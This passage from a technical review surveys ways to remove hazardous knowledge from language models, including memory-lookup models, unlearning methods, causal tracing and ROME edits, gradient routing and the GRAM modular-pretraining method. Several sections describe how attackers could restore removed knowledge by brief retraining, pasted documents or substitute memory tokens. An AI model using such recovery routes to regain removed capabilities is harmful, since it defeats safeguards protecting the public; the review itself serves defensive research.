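averaged over the forget set, where $\beta$ is a small constant. The pressure on an answer weakens as $\rho$ approaches zero. Gradient ascent has no such brake and goes on pushing long after the answer has become unlikely, which is one reason it does so much damage to the rest of the model.

After the deletion, the LMLM's p-value was above 0.05 and its utility had not fallen. The model treated with NPO lost utility and gave worse answers about the 190 authors it was supposed to remember. Feldman and colleagues repeated the test with a 360-million-parameter Co-LMLM, comparing it with NPO on an ordinary model of the same size, and found the same pattern.

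This is good evidence that deletion works when the weights never learned the facts. In a further check on the TOFU data, ordinary training quickly made the answers easy for the model to predict, while under LMLM training they stayed hard to predict throughout. But NPO had to remove facts from weights that already contained them, whereas the LMLM only had to lose access to facts its weights had never been trained to produce. The result therefore doesn't help a developer whose model has already learned hazardous biology through ordinary training.

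Zhao and colleagues warn against comparing two of the three utility measures across methods. Both measures use the probabilities that a model assigns to reference answers, and only the LMLM's reference answers contained lookups. The before-and-after comparison within each method is sounder, and it showed no loss of utility for the LMLM.

### What stays in the weights

TOFU shows what happens to completely annotated facts. Feldman and colleagues tested how much an LMLM's weights learn from a whole training corpus by stopping Co-LMLM from emitting the marker that triggers a lookup, so that it had to answer from its weights alone. The table shows the results, as percentages, for the 360-million-parameter model with web training and for an ordinary model trained on the same text.

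| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM with lookups blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA (rarely viewed subjects) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA Verified (hard short questions) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| T-REx (completing factual sentences) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore (biographies) | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

Feldman and colleagues emphasize how far the scores drop from the second column to the third, and conclude that knowledge has moved from the weights to the store. For removal, it is more useful to compare the first column (the ordinary model) with the third (the blocked model). If the weights had learned no facts, the blocked model would score no better than guessing. It scored about half as high as the ordinary model on TriviaQA, about two thirds as high on T-REx, and nearly as high on PopQA. Its biographies also had a higher FactScore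 than the ordinary model's, though a model can raise that score by making safer claims.

Some of the correct answers are guesses. A T-REx item can be as easy as completing "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian" with "actor", and the answer counts if it appears anywhere in the first five words. The ordinary model can guess too, however, and nobody has measured how much of either score comes from guessing. The blocked scores may also understate what the weights contain, because the model was trained throughout to make lookups at exactly the points where this test forbids them. A little retraining might teach it to answer without them. The earlier LMLM gave a similar result, scoring 38.5% on T-REx with its database switched off, against 52.0% for the ordinary model. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights.

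Facts can get into the weights through mistakes in the annotation. Feldman and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to check the annotations in 25 Wikipedia documents. The annotators had missed 19 of 723 facts, and training treats a missed fact like any other text. Other facts leaked through the questions. For example, a question about the position a scientist held "before becoming a reader" gave away a later step in his career. The miss rate was under 3%, and a model usually needs to see a fact many times to remember it reliably. But a widely known fact may appear in thousands of documents, so even a small share of missed mentions could provide enough repetitions.

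### Deletion built into other designs

*Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to image classifiers. Its system, MUNKEY, stores a key and a learned vector for each training image. A separate, frozen network computes the key from the image. During training, the classifier sees each image together with its vector, but one or the other is sometimes hidden so that the classifier cannot depend entirely on either. To classify a new image, the system finds the stored images with the most similar keys, runs the classifier once with each of their vectors, and averages the results. To make the system forget a training image, the developer deletes its key and vector.

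Laguna and colleagues deleted the entries for a random tenth of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They compared the result with a MUNKEY model retrained without those images, using three accuracy scores and the success rate of an attack that guesses whether a given image was in the training data. The average difference was 0.56 points. The best of the methods that change weights differed from its own retrained counterpart by 2.71 points. Those methods took between about two minutes and half an hour, while deleting the entries took practically no time.

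MUNKEY forgets that a particular photograph was in its training data, but it can still recognize what the photograph shows. The model retrained without the deleted images classified 92% of them correctly, because it had learned what cats and trucks look like from the remaining images. This is the right outcome for someone who has withdrawn consent to the use of a medical scan, but a developer removing hazardous knowledge wants to remove the ability itself. Deleting a tenth of the documents on a subject would probably leave most of that ability in place. Laguna and colleagues also offer no formal guarantee that the classifier's weights retain nothing about a deleted image.

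LMLMs and MUNKEY have to be built for deletion from the start. *Knowledge Externalization* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a finished model that handles both images and text, and moves chosen concepts out of its weights into "memory tokens", which are learned vectors held outside the model. The model then shows knowledge of a concept only when it is given that concept's token. A developer can edit the knowledge in a token, or combine tokens to restore several concepts at once.

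Reversible removal would suit a developer who wants a vetted laboratory to have certain knowledge that the public version of a model lacks. It also raises doubt about where the knowledge is stored. The token may contain all of it, or the weights may still contain most of it and the token may only make it usable again. If the weights still contain most of it, an attacker who has them could try to train a substitute token.

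### From invented authors to hazardous knowledge

The main burden of an LMLM is finding and marking the facts in the entire corpus before training. Feldman and colleagues annotated 90 billion tokens of web text with small, cheap models and consider the method affordable for hundreds of billions, but the largest models train on tens of trillions. Lookups also lengthen the text the model has to process. Nobody has yet trained a model with more than a few hundred million parameters this way from scratch.

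In return, the developer can wait until after training to decide which facts are dangerous. Data filtering, which leaves hazardous documents out of training, requires that decision beforehand, and a mistake is expensive to correct. An LMLM's annotators mark every fact they find, harmless or dangerous, so if a fact turns out to be dangerous two years later, the developer can still delete it. This is probably the strongest practical argument for the approach.

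How far the TOFU result extends to hazardous knowledge depends on how closely that knowledge resembles TOFU's facts, which are unusually easy to isolate. Each belongs to one invented person, no other document mentions it, and the experimenters know exactly which entries contain it. A fact about a real pathogen may appear in hundreds of papers and textbooks in different words, and the developer has to find every version among 2.2 billion entries. The lookup makes this harder because it accepts near matches. If the developer deletes "Kilimanjaro, country" but overlooks "Mount Kilimanjaro, location", the lookup will return the second entry for a query meant for the first. Even after a complete deletion, a user may be able to restore the knowledge by pasting a document that contains it into a prompt, since an LMLM is trained to use whatever text it is given.

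Much hazardous knowledge also does not consist of separate facts. A laboratory method, for example, is a series of steps with conditions, exceptions and common mistakes that makes sense only as a whole. Zhao and colleagues limit their claims to facts about named entities and leave more abstract knowledge as an open problem. Co-LMLM's entries are freer in form, but its annotators still look for the shortest piece of text that answers a question.

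The case for removability is weaker for memory tables than for LMLMs. Feldman and colleagues distinguish their own design from memory layers and Engram, arguing that nobody can directly inspect or edit what those tables contain. Someone who thinks this knowledge is removable can reply that switching Engram off harms factual recall far more than reading comprehension, and that the EngramEdit method changes facts by rewriting Engram's rows. But Engram's training does not skip the facts, so the backbone can learn them too.

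## The view that knowledge stays spread across the model

On the second view, a memory table gives the model one more place to store a fact but doesn't stop it from storing the fact elsewhere. Research on ordinary networks supports this view. Several times since 2020, researchers have worked out where a network seems to store a fact, but later tests have shown that the location was a poor guide to changing the fact.

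### Feed-forward layers as memories

An ordinary backbone already contains something much like a memory layer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treated the first grid of a feed-forward layer as a list of keys and the second as a list of values. With $x$ for the running state, the layer computes

$$\text{output} = \sum_i \max(0,\ x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

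where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of unit $i$. A memory layer computes a similar sum over the few best matches, while a feed-forward layer includes every unit with a positive score.

Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to by picking 160 units at random from a 16-layer model with 4,096 units per layer. For each unit, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students in language processing to look for common features. The students found at least one pattern for every unit. Patterns in the lower layers mostly concerned wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers more often concerned meaning, such as passages about television shows.

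A unit that responds to television shows is far from a record of a specific fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the units in a layer, or roughly 400 to 2,000 units. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's combined output favored a token that was not the top prediction of any single unit. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that these units are nearly as easy to interpret as the features extracted by sparse autoencoders, which are built for analyzing models. But even if each unit is easy to interpret, a fact is hard to remove when hundreds of units contribute to it.

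### Causal tracing, ROME and MEMIT

In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which measures where information about a fact passes through the network. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on the sentence and save its internal state at every token and layer. "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923.
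2. Run it again after adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and layer overwrite the state with the saved one, and let the later layers continue from there.

If the probability recovers in the third step, the restored state carried information about the answer:

$$\text{tracing effect} = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one state restored}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

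For example, if restoring a state raised the probability to 0.5, the effect would be 0.499. Repeating this for every token and layer produces a map of the effects for that fact. In practice, researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once (ten in the Space Needle example), so the map is fairly coarse. Averaged over many facts, the feed-forward effects were largest at the last token of the subject, in the early and middle layers.

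Meng and colleagues used this result to decide where to edit. Their method, ROME, changes the second grid $W$ of a single feed-forward layer. Suppose an editor wants the model to place the Space Needle in Portland. ROME records the vector $k$ that reaches $W$ at the last token of "Space Needle", and searches for an output $v^*$ that would make the model answer "Portland". It then changes $W$ so that $k$ produces $v^*$:

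$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

Multiplying $W_{\text{new}}$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$. The matrix $C$ summarizes the inputs that the layer receives on ordinary text, and including it keeps the change in the layer's output small for most of them. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default. MEMIT, a successor from the same year, can edit many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers.

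### Whether tracing shows where to edit

Hase and colleagues separately traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Many appeared to be outside layers 4 to 9, the range in which ROME and MEMIT edit successfully, with some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. These results count against the view that GPT-J stores facts in layer 6, which had seemed natural because ROME works well and tracing had guided its design.

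Hase and colleagues then edited each fact at several layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer. If it helps to edit a fact where the model stores it, edits should work better where the tracing effect is larger. But the correlation was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised that only to 94.8%.

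These figures partly reflect ROME's high success rate, which averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last and so left little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues therefore also tried MEMIT and two kinds of ordinary fine-tuning, and tested four other editing goals, including erasing a fact by making the true answer less likely. Across all these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

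Tracing may not show where an edit will work, because an edit can outweigh a stored fact without removing it. For example, GPT-J might add most of its signal for "Seattle" in layers 16 to 20 and still answer "Portland" after an edit at layer 6. Tracing finds where information passes in a normal run, not where a change would alter the answer. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do".

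A successful edit is weak evidence that the edited weights held the fact. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe a case in which the best possible edits at random locations changed a model's behavior as effectively as retraining the whole model. They conclude that such edits provide "little to no evidence" about location.

The layer a trace points to can also change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in".

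Other recent results are more favourable to tracing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing and editing success across layers was 0.98 in one such model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that, in models that process speech, layers with larger tracing effects also gave better edits. Both papers examine which layers are good to edit in general. Tracing could identify those layers correctly and still reveal little about how to edit one particular fact, which is what a developer removing a dangerous fact needs to know.

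### Tests with a known storage location

Hase and colleagues' result might only mean that causal tracing is bad at finding facts. To rule this out, other researchers have put knowledge into weights they chose and then tried to remove it.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested unlearning in two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using TOFU's invented authors. They first trained each model on the authors it should remember. They then trained it on the authors it should later forget, but let only a random tenth of the feed-forward value vectors change, so whatever the model learned about those authors had to be in that tenth. They ran four unlearning methods, once on that tenth and once on a different random tenth.

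Targeting the correct location gave no clear advantage. Lee and colleagues measured the balance between forgetting and retention in two ways, and in all 16 comparisons the difference could have been due to chance (every p-value was above 0.3). They also used three existing localization methods to choose which vectors to change in an ordinarily trained model, and all three scored lower than choosing vectors at random.

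Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, also found that knowing where a fact is stored does not reveal the best place to unlearn it. They added invented facts to a model through different sets of parameters, and built a score that almost perfectly identified the set holding each fact (0.981, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). That set was the better place to unlearn the fact in only 17 of 36 cases, about as often as expected by chance. For 35 of the 36 facts, the better choice was LoRA, a small set of added weights that developers often use to fine-tune models with little compute. The best place to act also depended on the unlearning method. When Qian and colleagues selected the most promising parameters separately for two closely related methods, only about 14% of all the parameters selected were chosen for both.

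In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about location. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people. For each group of people, they confined what the models learned to a chosen 5% of a set that included most of the weights. They then measured whether unlearning methods changed the right weights, again on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The best of three existing methods scored 0.515 in the smaller model. A simple method that they gave the correct location scored 0.915.

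Boglioni and colleagues also found that the simple method made some of the forgotten details harder to recover. They briefly trained each unlearned model on details of other invented people, then prompted it 200 times about each person it should have forgotten. With the correct location, the simple method leaked the fewest email addresses, but it did no better than the strongest existing method on phone and driver's license numbers.

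These results are compatible if location has little effect on whether a model stops giving an answer, but more on whether the answer can return. Lee and colleagues measured forgetting and retention without trying to recover the knowledge, while the advantage in *LACUNA* was clearest under attacks meant to recover it. But the evidence for this explanation is thin. The simple method in *LACUNA* differed from the other methods in both where and how it changed the weights, so location may not explain the whole advantage.

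### The argument applied to memory tables

The sceptical argument about tables is that ordinary training does not favour keeping each fact in one place, so the backbone may also learn a fact stored in the table and could still produce it after a developer clears the table.

A simplified case shows how two copies can form. Suppose the model only has to choose between "Tanzania" and "Kenya", and its score for "Tanzania" is the sum of a contribution $b$ from the backbone and a contribution $t$ from the table:

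$$p(\text{Tanzania}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b+t)}}$$

The prediction error depends only on the sum $b + t$, so each training step raises both $b$ and $t$, in proportion to how fast each learns. If both start at zero and learn equally fast, each will be 2 when the sum reaches 4 and the probability of "Tanzania" is 0.98. Clearing the table then leaves $b = 2$, and the probability is still 0.88. If the table learns nine times as fast as the backbone, $b$ reaches only 0.4, and clearing the table lowers the probability to 0.60, not far above chance.

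Training can store the same fact in both the memory table and the backbone, but the training method alone does not determine how much duplication occurs. Once the table predicts a fact well, the error is small, so the backbone learns little more about that fact. A table that learns quickly could therefore end up holding most of a fact even though no one designed the model to store it there.

A backbone can certainly hold facts, since ordinary models have nowhere else to store them. It is less certain that a backbone still learns facts when a separate store is available, but the limited-memory models in the previous section suggest that it does. Their weights learned some facts despite training designed to prevent it.

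The editing research is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that a remaining copy could produce the answer. Hase and colleagues showed that an edit in one place can override knowledge stored in another, but this can happen even if there is only one copy. Lee and colleagues confined the knowledge about the forgotten authors to one tenth of the value vectors, and unlearning elsewhere still suppressed it. Better evidence comes from tracing hazardous knowledge itself. Das and Roy found that the most important fifth of components accounted for 51% of the total effect in Gemma-3-4B and 47% in Phi-4-mini, somewhat less than in Qwen3-8B. About half of the effect therefore came from the other four fifths.

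Lessons from ordinary networks may also transfer poorly to memory tables. In an ordinary network, hundreds of units in every feed-forward layer respond to each token, and researchers need an indirect method such as tracing to estimate which ones matter. With an Engram table, a developer knows which rows the model reads. The developer can also switch the table off and measure directly what knowledge remains in the backbone, which tests the sceptical view better than any analogy with ROME.

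### Removing facts at the lookup stage

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, reply that earlier researchers were looking for the wrong thing. They divide how a model recalls a fact into two stages. In the lookup stage, feed-forward layers add information about the subject to the model's running state, for instance that an athlete plays basketball. In the extraction stage, later components pick out that information and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing measures effects on the final answer, so Guo and colleagues expected it to favour the extraction stage. Editing that stage could block one way of giving the answer but leave the information in the running state.

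Guo and colleagues located the lookup stage by training simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the internal state after each layer. The layers where accuracy rose sharply were the ones adding this information. They then fine-tuned only the feed-forward parts of those layers to make three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes.

When the questions were changed to multiple choice, models edited at the lookup stage gave the new answer more often than the other edited models, by over 40 percentage points. After most other edits, the classifiers could still identify the original sport from the early layers, in some cases almost perfectly. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to as much as 63% in models edited at the locations identified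 by causal tracing, but only to about 20% in those edited at the lookup stage.

Random guessing among three sports would be right about a third of the time, so an accuracy of 20% suggests that the model still tends to give the false sport it learned during editing, more than it suggests that the model has no information about the athlete. The retraining test also distinguished between the edited locations in only one of the tasks. When the models had to forget every athlete in one sport, the knowledge returned easily whichever location was edited, and with more varied facts it did not return for any location.

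Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, also found that it matters which weights an unlearning method changes. They identified hundreds of vectors in the weights of two open models that each encode a recognizable concept. Standard unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use, while directly erasing the vectors removed the associated knowledge.

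These findings give some support to the idea that memory tables could help with removal. An Engram table performs a similar lookup, so if removal works best at the lookup stage, the table is a sensible place to try it, unless the backbone's own layers also look up the same facts.

### The AI Engram estimator

*AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove knowledge precisely from ordinary weights, without a memory table. The name comes from the neuroscience term for the physical trace of a memory, and the method is unrelated to DeepSeek's Engram module.

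The method needs two sets of text, one about the subject to forget and one about everything to keep. The developer runs the model on both and collects the vectors that enter each layer's weight grid $W$. Let $X^+$ be the vectors from the text to forget and $X^-$ those from the text to keep. The memory trace $W^+$ is the part of $W$ that acts like $W$ on the first set and does nothing on the second, as nearly as possible:

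$$\min_{W^+}\ \lVert (W - W^+)X^+ \rVert^2 + \lVert W^+X^- \rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives a formula that requires no further training:

$$W^+ = W\,\Sigma^+(\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-)^{\dagger}, \qquad \Sigma^{\pm} = X^{\pm}X^{\pm\top}$$

The symbol $\dagger$ stands for a generalized inverse, which exists even when the ordinary inverse does not. To make the model forget the subject, the developer subtracts $W^+$ from $W$, usually after scaling $W^+$ down.

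A single direction in the input space shows what the formula does. If the text to forget has a strength of 9 in that direction and the text to keep has a strength of 1, subtracting the full trace removes 90% of the layer's response to that direction. If the two strengths are equal, it removes half, which also damages knowledge the developer wants to keep. This is a serious problem for hazardous biology, which shares most of its vocabulary and concepts with ordinary biology.

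Kwon and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B by removing a tenth of TOFU's invented authors. This took about two minutes, compared with tens of minutes for methods that retrain the model. Afterward, the model reproduced 2.8% of answer tokens, while the lowest share for any other method was 9.5%. However, three of the other methods had better overall scores. The largest gap was in privacy, where *AI Engram*'s method scored 0.65 and the best alternative scored 0.95. A model that had never seen the invented authors would score 1. The method may therefore suppress the facts so strongly that the model behaves differently from one that never learned them.

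The formula also produces a trace for any text, including text the model has never learned, because it uses only the inputs to each layer. Finding a trace is therefore not evidence that the model stored a memory there. Testing for a memory requires removing the trace and measuring the effect. In Llama-3.2-1B, the traces were strongest in the attention weights that determine which earlier tokens the model reads from, and in the feed-forward weights that determine which units become active. Editing only these weights worked as well as editing all the weights. These weights control access to information more than they supply it, so the edit may block access to a fact without removing it.

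*GROM* also calculates its edit directly, using a formula that shifts a layer's output on unwanted text while keeping it steady on other text. For the hazardous questions in WMDP, it pushes that output in a fixed random direction, much as RMU does. So a direct calculation can be fast and selective but still only disrupt how the model uses its knowledge.

If the *AI Engram* method does remove knowledge, it weakens the sceptical case. The method edits every layer, so knowledge could be spread across a model and still be removable. Developers would then have less reason to adopt a memory table for safety. However, the tests on language models covered knowledge about invented authors, not hazardous subjects.

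## The view that training must put the knowledge in its place

On the third view, a memory table or other separate module makes hazardous knowledge removable only if training puts the knowledge there and keeps it out of the backbone. A model may not learn to use the table under ordinary training. *Think Twice* (2026) describes two Metis-1.6 language models with hashed n-gram tables modelled on Engram. During training, the gates of both models closed to an average of at most 0.0141, and the table changed the running state by less than 1%. According to *Think Twice*, this happened because the layers before the table already combined neighbouring tokens and hash collisions made the lookups noisy. Removing the table was "close to free", so a developer who cleared it would have removed almost no knowledge.

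### Gradient routing and selective gradient masking

For each batch of text, a training step computes a gradient, which shows how the prediction error would change if each parameter changed slightly. Gradient routing, introduced by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, blocks parts of the gradient depending on what the text is. In its simplest form, the update to parameter $\theta_i$ on document $z$ is

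$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, m_i(z)\, \frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

where $L$ is the error, $\eta$ is the step size and $m_i(z)$ is a mask that the developer chooses. If the mask is 0 for virology documents, parameter $i$ learns nothing from them.

Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "DNA" and "influenza", and routed what the model learned from them to 80 feed-forward units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units damaged the whole model, and the error rose even more on general web text than on the biology texts supplied with WMDP. They repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text, then retrained it briefly on two biology documents. The error on biology was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for general text. Excluding the 20 tokens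 from the calculation barely changed the biology figure (0.17), so the deleted units had held more than those tokens.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, called selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Documents labelled as biology update only a reserved set of parameters. For some of the documents labelled as other subjects, the developer turns the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. The remaining documents train the whole model normally. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

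Shilov and colleagues tested the method on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer for biology. At the same level of general ability, the model was worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles. This is possible because a filter for biology articles misses the biology in articles on medicine and chemistry. The method needed about 5% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general ability. When retrained on biology, the model took 350 steps to catch up with an unfiltered model, while a model treated with RMU took 50.

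They also measured how much unlabelled text leaks into the rest of the model. They used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leak of about 0.7%. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. These models are tiny, and Shilov and colleagues note that even the Wikipedia model was too small for a meaningful WMDP score.

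Strict separation can also harm the model. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) masked gradients so that repeated documents updated one group of neurons and all other documents updated the rest. The model learned general language more slowly, because most of its neurons could not learn from the repeated documents. The two groups also came to depend on each other, so deleting one made the other perform worse.

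### How GRAM trains its modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe the largest test of routing so far. Their method, published in July 2026, is called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. It adds several small feed-forward networks to every feed-forward layer, one for each hazardous subject. With $h$ for the input to the layer, the output is

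$$\text{output} = E_{\text{core}}(h) + \sum_i m_i E_i(h)$$

where $E_{\text{core}}$ is the backbone's own feed-forward network, $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and the switch $m_i$ is 1 or 0. Every training batch contains text of one kind, which determines what is on and what learns:

| Batch | Parts switched on | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The backbone, and sometimes one random module | Everything switched on |
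| Virology text | The backbone and the virology module | The virology module always, the backbone sometimes |

Training uses two probabilities. The first, auxiliary spread, is the chance that the backbone learns from a batch of hazardous text. At 0, the backbone learns nothing directly from such text. The second, core robustness, is the chance that a random module is on during a batch of general text. Turning modules on at random trains the backbone to work with or without one, which addresses the dependence that Ghosal and colleagues found.

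After training, the developer deletes the modules for subjects a user should not have access to. A public version might have no modules, while a vetted laboratory's version keeps the one for virology.

### The compute ratio

Errors on different subjects are hard to compare, so Roland and colleagues convert each one into an amount of training. They train an ordinary model on all the data and record how its error on each subject falls as training proceeds. Another model's compute ratio on a subject is the fraction of that training run the ordinary model needed to reach the same error.

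For example, suppose the ordinary model's error on virology text after $s$ steps is $10\,s^{-0.1}$. After the full 100,000 steps, its error is 3.16. A GRAM model without its virology module has an error of 3.39, which the ordinary model reached at step 50,000. The GRAM model's compute ratio is therefore 50,000/100,000, or 0.5. A small rise in error can mean a large drop in the ratio.

The ratio for a removed subject does not fall to zero, because much of a virology paper is ordinary English and general science, so the fair comparison is with a model that never saw the subject. Roland and colleagues made that comparison first with a 26-million-parameter model and children's stories. They treated four of the 48 story topics as the subjects to control. "Retraining" in the table means 75 training steps on 128 stories from each removed topic.

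| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Data filtering here means training a separate model for each combination of topics. The LoRA method trains a backbone on general text only, freezes it, then adds and trains a small set of weights for each topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that pushes a finished model towards random guessing on the unwanted text. After retraining, the MaxEnt model was almost as good at the removed topics as a model that had never unlearned them, while GRAM still matched data filtering.

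Roland and colleagues also varied the two probabilities in the story experiments. Raising auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 increased the ratio for kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also increased the ratio for removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89, so a developer has to give up some removability to get a better model. With core robustness at its maximum, the backbone came to rely on the modules, and deleting them lowered its ratio on general stories to 0.79.

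### Results on hazardous subjects

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The training data had 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general scientific papers. It also had about 40 million tokens for each of four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each module was a tenth as wide as the backbone's feed-forward network. Auxiliary spread was 0.5, so the backbone learned from about half of the hazardous batches.

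Despite that leak, GRAM came close to data filtering on general text, on kept subjects and on removed ones. It needed one training run to produce five versions of the model, while filtering needed five. Roland and colleagues then retrained each model on about half a million tokens of each removed subject, roughly 1.3% of what the full training data contained on that subject. This reversed most of MaxEnt's effect but little of GRAM's. The test represents an attacker with few resources, and the researchers expect more data would partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

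LoRA did about as well as GRAM in this experiment. LoRA keeps hazardous text away from the backbone by training on it later, so routing within a single run isn't the only way to separate knowledge. GRAM did better when several modules were on together. With all four on, GRAM's virology score held steady, while the LoRA model got worse on every subject.

Another comparison supports the third view more directly. Using 100-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as LoRA weights and the LoRA method's added weights as small feed-forward networks. These swaps made little difference to how well the knowledge separated, which depended mainly on the training procedure.

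They also trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more data for larger models. At every size GRAM stayed close to filtering, and for both methods the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as models grew. This is probably because small models improve on specialist text mainly by learning English, while large ones also learn the specialism, which they can't do without the relevant data. But the ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, larger models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones, as Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues point out in a blog post.

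The evidence is most limited for the largest models, because the two largest sizes were each run only once. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM scored unexpectedly high on virology, the subject it was meant to keep. Roland and colleagues attribute this to changing how they combined gradients without also showing the model hazardous text less often, as the change required.

### Missing labels and absorption

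All of these results are for training data in which someone has labelled every hazardous document. In a separate experiment with 400-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled text as general text. For batches of unlabelled text, GRAM kept the backbone and all four modules on and trained them all.

GRAM removed substantially more hazardous knowledge than data filtering, which is usually the standard that other methods try to match. With every module deleted, GRAM's compute ratio on the hazardous subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its ratio on general text was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering, so general damage to the model does not explain the gap.

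The proposed explanation is absorption, an idea from Cloud and colleagues. Training on labelled documents first makes a module good at predicting virology text. When an unlabelled virology document arrives, the module already predicts much of it, so little error remains for the backbone to learn from. This effect could be strong. In the simplified Kilimanjaro case from the previous section, if the module alone already gives "Tanzania" a probability of 0.98, the training signal for the backbone to learn the fact is about 28 times weaker than if the model gave the two countries equal probability.

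Absorption happens only if the module is on while the model processes unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues did not see absorption in an older design, DEMix, which passes each document through only one specialized module. Shilov and colleagues found more direct evidence when they measured gradients in their bilingual model without masks. Spanish text mainly changed the reserved parameters, while English text mainly changed the others. Roland and colleagues have not confirmed that absorption explains their result.

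Roland and colleagues' test was also easier than real labelling, because they removed labels at random, so the labelled half contained every kind of hazardous document that the unlabelled half did. A real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds, such as otherwise harmless articles that contain a dangerous passage. If the module has never learned from documents like those, it may absorb little of their content. They list such errors as a subject for future work.

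Roland and colleagues measured only prediction error in their tests of GRAM, which may not show whether a model could help someone carry out a dangerous task. They don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also warn that a hazardous subject may overlap too much with a useful one for any method to separate them. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used GRAM in its production models. A developer cannot apply GRAM to a finished model, because the routing has to happen during the original training.

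### Isolating single documents

GRAM separates a few broad subjects, whereas memorization sinks, which Ghosal and colleagues proposed as an alternative to strict masking, work on single documents. Each document has an identifier that switches on its own random subset of "sink" neurons, while the shared neurons are always on. Both groups of neurons learn from the document, but other documents interfere less with the sinks, so the document's peculiar details build up there. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap in error between memorized stories and new ones.

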